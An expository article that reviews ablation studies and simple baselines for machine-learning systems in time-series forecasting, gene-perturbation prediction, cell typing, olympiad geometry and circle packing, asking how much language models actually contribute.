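Removing the prompt eliminates more than half of the language model's advantage on unseen data and most of its small advantage on familiar data. The language model does contribute by reading the description in the prompt, but an ordinary network could also use the prompt's minimum, maximum and median if it received them as numbers. A fairer deletion test would give it those numbers.

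Trying a prompt of the same length with the wrong content would also help. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Text Actually Help?*, examined two systems that combine time series with written reports. They found that the text part of each system produced nearly the same output whatever the report contained, so they attribute the reported gains to the design of the network and not to the information in the text. Qiu and colleagues' prompts may well work better than the text in these two systems.

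### Why random weights did worse than no model

Under pre-alignment, the pretrained version beat the one with random weights on all 17 datasets. The version without the language model also beat the random one, on all 17 datasets by MAE and on 15 by MSE, so the first result is weaker evidence for pretraining than it looks.

This happens because the language model stays frozen in this design. With random weights, every patch passes through many layers of arbitrary calculations that training cannot change, and the encoder and the projection have to learn to work around them. Deleting the model connects the two directly. Like the random goals in the first section, random weights therefore make the language model's contribution look larger than it is.

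On air-quality data from Beijing, for example, the MAE was 0.445 with pretrained weights, 0.464 with random weights and 0.451 with no language model. The pretrained model's advantage is 0.019 over random weights but only 0.006 over no language model. On the hourly transformer data, the choice of control reverses the result. The MAE was 0.445 with pretrained weights, which is better than the 0.460 with random weights but worse than the 0.432 with no language model.

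Random weights don't cause this harm when researchers can train them. Under post-alignment, the random version beat deletion on seven of the 10 familiar datasets and all seven unseen ones, so a large trainable network was useful even though it had never processed any text. The pretrained version had a lower error than this stronger control on 12 of the 17 datasets. This is better evidence that learning from text helps, because the two versions have the same structure and training apart from the pretraining.

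Another recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026), a paper on forecasting chaotic systems, replaced GPT-2's blocks with a randomly initialised transformer of the same depth and width. The version with GPT-2 was generally more accurate.

### Where the two studies agree

The two studies mostly tested different things, although Qiu and colleagues present their findings as overturning the earlier negative results. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from systems trained on one dataset at a time, while Qiu and colleagues ran their ablation on systems trained on many datasets together. Even there, deleting the model worked better on four of the 10 familiar datasets under pre-alignment, and Tan and colleagues had also used all four.

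Together, the studies suggest that there is little reason to use a language model of this kind in a forecaster trained and used on the same source. A system trained on many sources and applied to a new one will probably benefit, usually modestly. Using a larger model does not reliably increase the benefit. When Qiu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with two newer Qwen-3 models under pre-alignment, the average error on unseen data rose slightly with both.

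Neither study shows that the benefit comes from knowledge of the world. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. They trained a Qwen model on time series, starting either from its pretrained weights or from random ones. The model with random weights needed about 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error, but eventually became competitive. They think that text contains patterns such as repetition and trends, so a language model can reuse what it has learned about them. They expect this to help most when data are scarce or the distribution changes. Qiu and colleagues' results fit the prediction about distribution changes, but the test with 10% of the data does not support the one about scarce data.

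The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence mixed. It recommends a comparison that uses the same datasets, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds, and reports paired uncertainty intervals. Qiu and colleagues used a single fixed seed, so their results do not show how much the 12-to-5 split would change if they retrained the systems.

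All of this concerns language models that researchers have rebuilt to process numbers. But prompting a current model directly, with the series and its context written out as text, can work very well. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of what happens after an intervention, leading language models used this way were the strongest models tested, beating networks built specifically for time series.

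### Comparison with simple forecasting rules

Deleting the language model still leaves a trained network, so neither ablation study tests whether forecasting needs machine learning at all. The usual deterministic baseline is the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. For hourly electricity use, it predicts that use at 9 a.m. tomorrow will equal use at 9 a.m. today.

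Recent networks easily beat the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-2 is a large forecasting network trained on time series instead of text, and *Chronos-2* (2026) measures its skill as the average relative improvement over that forecast. On the 100 forecasting tasks in *TabPFN-3* (2026), Chronos-2's skill was 35.5% for single-value forecasts. It won 87% of its comparisons with other methods, while the seasonal naive forecast won 20% of its own.

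A stronger classical method closes part of the gap. AutoARIMA automatically fits a standard statistical formula to each series. For forecasts that include a range of uncertainty, *fev-bench* (2025) reports scores on a smaller version of the same benchmark of 31.4% for AutoARIMA, 51.1% for Chronos-2, and 30.9% for an older neural network called DeepAR. A system that beats only the seasonal naive forecast may therefore be worse than a method that needs no neural network.

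A linear forecast multiplies each past reading by a learned weight and adds up the results. Xu and colleagues recall that a well-tuned linear model matched many of the leading transformers of its time, although Nguyen and colleagues note that later transformers did better. In a similar test, Tan and colleagues deleted GPT-2 from OneFitsAll, which by their description left only rescaling and two linear layers. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the version that matched the GPT-2 version was essentially a linear forecast.

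The ranking can also depend on what is being predicted. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tests whether forecasting networks can predict when rare events will occur. On sales data from the retailer Favorita, a reference method that needs no training outscored Chronos-Bolt, Timer and two versions of Moirai, all large networks trained on time series. Chronos-2 beat the reference method on one of the two measures and scored slightly worse on the other.

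## Predicting the effect of gene changes against simple arithmetic

Researchers in biology have trained networks similar to language models on data from cells instead of text. As with language models in forecasting, simple methods matched or beat these networks, and other researchers replied that the tests were at fault.

Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes but use them to different degrees. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, so biologists count RNA to measure each gene's activity, or *expression*. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, then count the RNA in thousands of individual cells. Such a change, called a *perturbation*, usually alters the activity of other genes too. The model's task is to predict the new activity of every gene without the experiment. Humans have roughly 20,000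 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million pairs that could be perturbed together, too many to test in a laboratory.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, looked promising for this. scGPT was trained on more than 33 million human cells and scFoundation on more than 50 million, according to *LAIOR*, a paper that tests both. During training, the network is given part of a cell's measurements and predicts the rest, so it has to learn which genes rise and fall together. Its developers hoped it could then predict how changing one gene would affect the others. However, most of the cells in these collections were unaltered. Two genes may rise together because a third controls both, in which case changing one of them doesn't affect the other.

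### Adding up two measured effects

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven networks: scGPT, scFoundation, GEARS, CPA, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE. GEARS and CPA are smaller networks built to predict perturbations. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE are general models of cells, to which the researchers added a simple output layer for this task.

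The first test used data from an experiment on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. Biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of switching on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

They compared the networks with two deterministic baselines. The *no-change* baseline predicts that every gene stays as it was in unaltered cells, much like the do-nothing agent in tests of AI agents. The *additive* baseline takes the measured effect of gene A alone and the measured effect of gene B alone, and adds them:

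prediction for A and B = (level with A on) + (level with B on) − (level in unaltered cells)

The last term is there because both measurements include the cell's starting level. The levels are logarithms, so adding two effects multiplies the underlying changes. If A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the prediction is that together they increase it sixfold.

In this invented example, biologists switch on A and B and measure three other genes.

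| | Gene X | Gene Y | Gene Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cells | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A on | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| B on | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Additive prediction for both | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Measured with both on | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

For gene X, the prediction is 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5. The error is the distance between the predicted and measured levels:

additive error = √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.83

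no-change error = √(1.3² + 1.1² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.84

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues calculated this distance over the 1,000 genes most active in unaltered cells. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, even though their training data included 62 pairs and the baseline used none. The result was the same with other sets of genes and with a measure that compares the direction of the changes instead of their size.

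The additive baseline can never predict a departure from the sum, which biologists call a *genetic interaction*. Gene Z, for example, fell by only 0.7 instead of the 1.5 that the baseline predicted. Finding interactions is a main reason for studying pairs. The researchers found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They checked whether the networks' predictions departed from the sum for the same combinations. No network found interactions better than the no-change baseline.

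A rule that predicts no change can still find some interactions. In the example, its predictions differ from the sum by 1.5 for genes X and Z and by 1.0 for gene Y, so its top candidates are X and Z, the genes that A and B affect most. It is right about Z but wrong about X. The most common interactions in the real data were effects weaker than the sum predicts, as with Z, and a rule that always predicts too little change will find some of those.

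Several of the networks behaved much like this rule. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction whichever genes the biologists had switched on. The same two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions because most of the networks predicted almost no change in them, even though switching on single genes affected them strongly.

### Genes missing from the training data

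Addition doesn't work when nobody has measured the single effects. The second test therefore asked for the effect of one gene that was absent from the training perturbations, using three datasets in which biologists had turned genes down. One simple control was the *mean* baseline, which predicts the average of all the training perturbations, whichever gene has changed. The other was a linear model:

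Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the activity of each measured gene under each perturbation, and b is the mean baseline. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, which a standard statistical method extracts from the training data. P describes each perturbation with the changed gene's ten numbers from G. Fitting the model means choosing the 100 numbers in W. To predict the effect of changing a new gene, the researchers put that gene's ten numbers into P. If W were all zeros, the model would always predict the mean baseline.

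None of the networks in this test consistently beat either the linear model or the mean baseline. The researchers left out CPA, which was not designed for unseen genes, and scFoundation, which needed genes that the data mostly lacked.

Because the linear model accepts any description of the genes, the researchers also ran a test closer to an ablation. They used the descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of cells as G. The linear model then did at least as well as scGPT's own prediction layers, and it beat the mean baseline. But it did not consistently beat the version whose ten numbers came from the training data. The learned descriptions were therefore of some use, but not reliably more than a description that took seconds to compute.

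The only method that consistently beat all the others was the same linear model with P taken from a separate perturbation dataset. For two of the three test datasets, that separate dataset came from a different type of cell. Measurements of the effects of gene changes improved predictions more than data from a much larger collection of undisturbed cells.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the networks. The researchers asked the original developers to check their code, and when a correction from CPA's developers made the results worse, they kept the uncorrected version. But they used default settings where possible, capped training at three days, and tested on only four datasets, three of them from K562 cells. Other groups found much the same with different data. *Systema* compared simple averages with CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found them comparable. *Simple controls exceed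 best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reported a simple baseline that beat the best networks.

Earlier results looked better partly because they were compared with weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, with a rule that predicts no change, and with a linear calculation on a network of gene relationships. CPA was a weak baseline for unseen genes, for the reason already given. scGPT's developers included a linear model, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think it was set up in a way that made it predict no change for any unseen gene.

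### Were the metrics too insensitive?

The main objection is that predictions with no useful content score well on the usual metrics. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why the mean baseline scores so well.

The first is that altered cells may all differ from unaltered ones in the same way, whichever gene has changed. A common metric, Pearson delta, is the correlation between predicted and measured changes from unaltered cells. If most of the change is shared, the average of all perturbations correlates well with each of them. In 10,000 simulated datasets, the mean baseline tended to score higher when this shared difference was larger (correlation 0.54). The remedy is to measure changes from the average altered cell instead.

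The second reason is that most perturbations affect few genes. An error measure that counts thousands of genes equally will hardly register a model that gets those few right. Mejia and colleagues therefore weight the genes:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (measuredᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

To get the weights, they calculate how clearly each gene's activity under this perturbation differs from its activity under all the others. They rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1, square them, and divide each by their total. Scores of 10, 4 and 1 for three genes become weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the prediction for the first gene is off by two units, that adds 3.6 (0.9 × 2²) to the error. The same mistake on the third gene adds nothing, although an unweighted measure would count both equally.

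A later preprint from the same group, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, proposes testing the metrics before testing the models. Researchers *calibrate* a metric by using it to score two reference predictions. The negative control, such as the mean baseline, should score badly because it contains nothing specific to the perturbation. The positive control should score about as well as the data allow. In the earlier paper, Mejia and colleagues created a positive control by splitting the cells that had received a perturbation into two halves and using one half to predict the other. This predicts about as well as repeating the experiment would.

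With invented scores for two metrics, the calculation looks like this:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline (negative control) | 0.980 | 0.05 |
| Model | 0.982 | 0.35 |
| Other half of the cells (positive control) | 0.985 | 0.65 |

model's position = (model − negative control) / (positive control − negative control)

The model scores 40% of the way up the usable range on metric 1 and 50% on metric 2, so the metrics roughly agree. But suppose that choosing different test genes shifts scores by 0.01. This shift is twice the whole usable range on metric 1, so both the model and a repeat of the experiment would appear to tie with the mean baseline. The model's tie on metric 1 is therefore no evidence against it. A tie on metric 2, however, would mean that the model had failed to predict effects that the data clearly contain.

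Real metrics can be this insensitive. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that, on a large dataset, the predictions of all the models it tested correlated strongly with overall activity levels but much more weakly with changes in those levels.

Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, the preprint found that ordinary squared error and Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics did consistently better. On those metrics, deep networks beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines. This is a serious challenge to the earlier results for unseen genes, where the networks roughly tied with the mean.

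This argument is a weaker answer to the results for pairs, where the networks clearly lost to the additive baseline. A metric that shows such a clear difference is not insensitive. The additive baseline isn't "uninformative" either, since it uses two real measurements. Even on the metrics that the preprint favours, networks beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

Which metric would be better is also debatable. In the weighted error, a gene that does not respond has almost no weight, so a model can predict false changes in many such genes with little effect on its score. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, raise the related problem that scoring only the genes that change most leaves no negative examples in the test. They accept that shared differences inflate Pearson delta, but say it is unclear what a good baseline would be when changes are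 measured from the average altered cell. *AmbiModBench* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks don't test which metrics would detect a prediction assigned to the wrong gene.

### Newer models and the 2026 contest

The most favourable recent result for deep learning comes from Google DeepMind. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on more than 564 million cell profiles and then on measured responses to 15,905 perturbations, including drugs and gene changes. CellGemma predicts how a response differs from the average response, so learning the average alone would not improve its score. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the mean baseline and 31% for the best published model that covers a similar range of tasks.

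CellGemma beat the mean baseline in all 32 tests, but by less on gene changes than on the rest. Averaging the published correlations gives:

| | CellGemma | Mean baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tests with gene changes | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 24 tests with drugs, immune signals or patient data | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Three of the gene tests use the same gene-pair experiment as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. CellGemma's lead is largest, 0.74 to 0.53, when the training data include both genes of the pair. The additive baseline is strongest in this case, but the main comparison leaves it out. CellGemma has therefore beaten the control that many earlier models failed to beat, but it has not yet been shown to beat the additive baseline, which outperformed those models most clearly.

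Averages over a whole test set may also hide what networks are good at. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) sorted perturbations by how well a simple baseline already predicts them. Baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. On the cases where baselines did poorly, scGPT, GEARS and a third network were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly they respond.

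This selection favours the networks, although it is sensible to compare methods where they can differ. If two methods are equally good but make different mistakes, each will look better on the cases where the other fails. In the ticket example from the first section, the selection depended on whether a rule covered the ticket, not on whether the control had got it wrong. A similar selection here would use something known in advance, such as whether anyone has measured the gene in another type of cell.

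Contests run by the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, provide evidence from teams that are all trying to win. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a regression model of a type first described in 1970 led the 2025 contest for a while and finished 15th. Over 300 teams submitted final entries, according to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

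The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in three types of cell for which they had no perturbation data. They could use experiments on other cells, and public data on K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The results were announced in November. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams with published methods all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells.

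The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, using its own very large collection of perturbation experiments and statistical methods for weighting them. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using 222 public datasets and no pretrained model. A team from the company Xaira came third, also with 0.33, using a large model trained on more than 37 million cells. That team too combined the model's output with measured responses and corrected it statistically. Without an ablation, it is impossible to tell from the ranking how much the large model added to its score.

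The ten best models on the validation data also predicted effects that were too similar across cells. Their predictions for the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to a measurement taken directly from another cell line. The winning model typically predicted that about 500 genes would change significantly, compared with 22 to 44 in the real validation experiments. A weighted error can miss false changes like these.

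At the end of 2026, a good new model can beat the average response, so the claim that deep learning adds nothing to this task is out of date. For pairs of genes, the baseline is still the sum of each gene's effect measured alone. For a new cell type, it is the same gene's measured effect in another cell type.

### Labelling cells

Researchers also use these models to identify cell types, for example to separate immune cells from tumour cells. *Simple models beat complex AI in cell typing* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results of a study in *Scientific Reports* that compared scGPT with classical methods on 1.3 million cells from six public collections. The simplest control was logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of gene activities into a probability for each cell type.

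Logistic regression scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on macro-F1 across the six collections. On breast cancer cells, the study also retrained all of scGPT for the task:

| Method on breast cancer cells | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on scGPT's set of genes | 0.993 |
| scGPT, fully retrained | 0.975 |
| scGPT's description of each cell, classified by XGBoost | 0.972 |

The regression's predicted probabilities were also accurate, differing from its actual success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points on average in every collection. They were much less accurate when the same regression used scGPT's description of each cell instead of the gene measurements.

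With scores this close to 1, a pretrained model had almost no room to show an advantage. The classifiers also trained on labelled cells from the same collection as the test cells, which suits a simple method. Pretraining would be more likely to help with few labelled cells or with data from a new laboratory, but the study didn't test either case.

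## Olympiad geometry with random points in place of a language model

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, includes geometry problems that require a proof. In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a system that solved 25 of 30 such problems, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. A language model suggests additions to the diagram, and ordinary code does the deductions. Another team later built a system that makes the additions at random and uses different deduction code, and it also solved 25. To judge whether this shows that the model was unnecessary, we need to know what else differed between the two systems.

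### How the model and the engine share the work

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two parts that take turns. The *symbolic engine* applies fixed rules to the facts given in the problem, for example that two triangles with two pairs of equal angles are similar. It also writes equal angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them for new equalities. It stops when it has proved the goal or can deduce nothing more. The same problem always leads to the same deductions, so the engine alone is a deterministic baseline.

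The engine can only deduce facts about points that are already in the diagram, and many proofs need another one. For example, the task might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC. The engine can't prove this with only these three points. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, and joining it to A splits the triangle into two smaller ones, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC, BD equals CD because D is the midpoint, and both triangles share the side AD. All three sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

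No rule produces D, so the language model in AlphaGeometry has to choose it from an unlimited number of possible points, most of which are useless. Given the problem, the model outputs one construction, such as "the midpoint of BC", and the engine runs again. If there is still no proof, the model adds another point. The search keeps up to 512 sequences of constructions at a time, each up to 16 constructions long.

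The model learned from synthetic problems instead of human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random diagrams, ran the engine on them, and traced each deduced fact back to what its proof required. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the fact. Those points served as examples of useful additions, and about 9 million of the 100 million training proofs contained them.

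The engine does all the deducing, so a bad suggestion wastes time but should not produce a wrong proof. The system also runs the engine alone before using any suggested points, so with any proposer it will solve at least as many problems as the engine does by itself.

### The original controls

Trinh and colleagues tried several proposers with the same engine.

| Source of the extra points | Problems solved, out of 30 |
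|---|---|
| None: the engine alone | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's own model | 25 |

AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems with the language model than without it, and 7 more than with the heuristics in the model's place. To match AlphaGeometry's computing time, the researchers gave the heuristics 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. The gap was narrower on a second set of 231 mostly easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the heuristics 92.2%.

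They also weakened the model and its search. The model solved 21 problems without its first stage of training, which covered all the synthetic proofs, and 23 without the second, which concentrated on extra points. It also solved 21 when the search used 8 sequences instead of 512, and 21 when each sequence was limited to two constructions.

GPT-4 added only one problem to the engine's total, so a general language model of that period was not much help. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports similarly modest gains from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, typically on easier problems that needed at most one extra construction. But none of the controls in the original comparison added points at random, so it is hard to tell how much of AlphaGeometry's gain came from choosing good points and how much from trying many.

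### Proving theorems by algebra

A rival method needs no extra points. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. For the triangle above, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The equal sides give one equation, and the equal angles require another:

given: h = AB² − AC² = 2cx − c² = 0

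to prove: g = y(c − x) − yx = y(c − 2x) = 0

Multiplying out gives c·g = −y·h. Since h is zero, c·g is also zero. B and C are different points, so c is not zero, and g must be zero. Wu's method carries out this kind of elimination mechanically for much larger sets of equations. Its drawback is that a person would not find the resulting calculation instructive as a proof.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, using an existing program with a limit of 48 hours per problem. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems for another implementation and solved 15, even though four of the 30 could not be expressed in its format. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. The original comparison therefore underestimated Wu's method by at least five problems.

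Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run side by side until either succeeded, solved 21 problems. Against this control, AlphaGeometry's lead shrinks from seven problems to four. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry could not, so combining it with the full system solved 27. Adding the language model to the engine and Wu's method therefore raised the total by six, which is evidence that the model contributed something neither classical method could supply.

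### What happened with random points

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing baseline, a random proposer in place of the language model. The proposer picks a construction at random and applies it to randomly chosen objects. It might reflect one point in another or take the midpoint of two points. The engine then runs, and if it fails, the program starts again with different points.

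Their main system, HAGeo, also uses no neural network, but it chooses points more carefully. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. Olympiad proofs often depend on such points. HAGeo picks from these candidates at random, adding points in six rounds before each run of the engine.

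On the 30 olympiad problems, the new engine solved 15 alone and 25 with random points, while HAGeo solved 28. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found that one of its 25 published proofs assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. AlphaGeometry's language model only proposes points and its engine makes the deductions, so the mistake came from the engine.

Thirty problems are too few to rank these systems. AlphaGeometry failed on six and HAGeo on two. If HAGeo's two failures are also among AlphaGeometry's six, the results differ on four problems, all solved only by HAGeo. If the failures do not overlap, HAGeo alone solved six problems and AlphaGeometry alone solved two. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test in either case.

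Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 more problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. They ran AlphaGeometry themselves and gave the other two systems 2,048 attempts at each problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
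| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The random proposer solved 27 more problems than AlphaGeometry, and this lead came entirely from the two easier groups. On problems rated 4 or higher, both solved 15.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between random points and HAGeo, which used the same engine and the same number of attempts. HAGeo solved 59 more problems, a difference of 14 percentage points, so it matters which points a system adds. Even with 8,192 attempts, four times as many as HAGeo had, random points solved only 218 problems, 45 fewer than HAGeo. It is still unclear whether AlphaGeometry's model chooses points better than chance.

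### What else changed besides the proposer

The comparison with AlphaGeometry is not enough to answer that, because Duan and colleagues also replaced the engine. Their new engine took an average of 1.75 seconds per olympiad problem, while AlphaGeometry's took 42.77 seconds on the same machine, about 24 times as long. At those speeds, 64 processor cores can run AlphaGeometry's engine about 8,000 times in 90 minutes and the new one about 197,000 times.

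To fit AlphaGeometry into that time limit for the 409 problems, the researchers had to cut its search. They kept 16 sequences instead of 512 and limited each to 8 constructions instead of 16, though the model made 64 suggestions at each point instead of 32. These settings reduced the maximum number of constructions it could try per problem from about 230,000 to about 7,200. With a cut of similar size in the original paper, AlphaGeometry solved four fewer of the 30 olympiad problems, so it probably solved fewer of the 409 as well.

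Duan and colleagues gave the random proposer 2,048 attempts to roughly match the number of engine runs AlphaGeometry got, so it did not win simply by making more attempts. But they also stopped every engine run after 60 seconds. That limit is much tighter for an engine that averages 43 seconds, and extra points slow it down further. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) note in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the old engine's search for similar triangles can grow with the eighth power of the number of points. In the worst case, going from 12 points to 15 would make that search take six times as long. Some of the language model's good suggestions may have failed only because the engine ran out of time.

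The new engine's rules may explain the result on the 30 olympiad problems. The search cut and the 60-second limit cannot, because AlphaGeometry's score there comes from its original, much larger search. The new engine can prove that two points constructed differently are the same point. For example, if lines a and b cross at X and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle, it can be easier to add a point Y where line a meets the circle, prove that Y is also on line b, and conclude that X and Y are the same point. AlphaGeometry's engine could not reason this way because it treats all points as distinct. Chervonyi and colleagues added the same ability to AlphaGeometry2 and call it crucial for hard problems.

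Testing the engines without extra points would not reveal this advantage, because it only helps once something has added Y. The old engine solves 14 problems alone and the new one 15, but with extra points the gap may be much larger. Random points on the new engine solved seven more problems than hand-written heuristics did on the old one, which suggests that it is. That lead probably doesn't come from the choice of points, since random selection involves no skill, although the old heuristics were narrow and random points are at least varied.

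The geometric language changed too. AlphaGeometry describes a diagram using only points, while the new system also has lines and circles as objects. Duan and colleagues corrected the translations by hand and adjusted their own versions of the problems to match AlphaGeometry's as closely as possible.

### The swap that would settle it

The scores on the 30 problems fill only part of the table that the question requires.

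| Source of the extra points | AlphaGeometry's engine | The new engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| Random | not tested | 25 |
| Heuristics | 18 (older set) | 28 (HAGeo) |
| Language model | 24 or 25 | not tested |

The easier of the two missing experiments is to run the random proposer in AlphaGeometry's own engine, with the same number of engine runs and the same time limit as the language model. If the random proposer solved about 24 problems, the language model would have added little. If it solved 16, the language model would have made a real contribution, and the later result would be mostly due to the new engine.

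Putting the language model into the new engine takes more work because the model learned which points help from the old engine's proofs, and Trinh and colleagues note that a good choice of points depends on the engine. A fair test would retrain the model on proofs from the new engine, count its running time, and repeat the random runs with several seeds.

*GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment. It introduces another engine and a model trained to read both the text and the diagram. It also tests heuristics like HAGeo's on three engines, including the open-source Newclid.

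| Source of the extra points | Engine | Of 30 | Of 409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Newclid | 23 | 249 |
| Heuristics | AlphaGeometry2 | 25 | 231 |
| Heuristics | GenesisGeo | 26 | 270 |
| Trained model | GenesisGeo | 29 | 278 |

Changing the engine while keeping the same heuristics moved the larger score by up to 39 problems, while replacing the heuristics with the model on the same engine moved it by 8. If both proposers had similar budgets, the model's advantage over good heuristics is small and may be due to chance. A lead of 8 is statistically significant only if fewer than 14 of the 409 problems were solved with one proposer but not the other. The experiment confirms that the engine has a large effect, but it has no random proposer, so it does not fill the gap in the earlier table.

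So far, Duan and colleagues have shown that a system can reach AlphaGeometry's score on these 30 problems without a language model, so the score is poor evidence of what a language model can do. Their result does not show that AlphaGeometry would have done as well without its language model.

Later systems with language models solve more problems. AlphaGeometry2 solves all 30, while its engine alone solves 15. On a larger set of 50, covering every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, it solves 42 and its engine alone solves 16. Much of that gain seems to require little training, since one of its models solved 27 of the 50 after only 250 training steps. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that proposes intermediate claims as well as points solves 44 of the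 50. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores on that year's whole Olympiad, including the problems outside geometry.

### Packing circles with and without a language model

The same question arises for a different kind of system in packing problems. In one such problem, the aim is to fit a given number of circles into a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found new packings for this problem by having language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeping the versions that scored well.

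Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, wrote the problem as equations and inequalities and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. For 32 circles, the solvers reached a sum of radii of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. The improvement is less than 0.1%, but the solvers used no method designed for packing. People had to write the equations, although for circles this takes only the textbook definitions.

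Language models can also call such software from the programs they write. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, read the successive programs that a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for the 26-circle problem. On their scale, 1.0 equals AlphaEvolve's result. In one run, the score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84 when a program first called an optimiser from SciPy, a standard scientific library. Another run arranged circles in rows by hand for 437 rounds without scoring above 0.82, then reached 0.98 when the next program called SciPy.

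The optimiser does much of the solving here, but the model still has to choose to use it, state the constraints and supply a starting layout. The model also has to avoid using an optimiser when it is the wrong choice. On a problem about spreading 16 points evenly, programs that called SciPy scored 0.14 lower on average than those that did not, and the best runs used a simple formula to place the points on two rings.

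A person can also supply the key idea through the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues tested the ShinkaEvolve system on circle packing. With its usual prompt, which recommends SciPy among other expert hints, the system reached its published result in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three.

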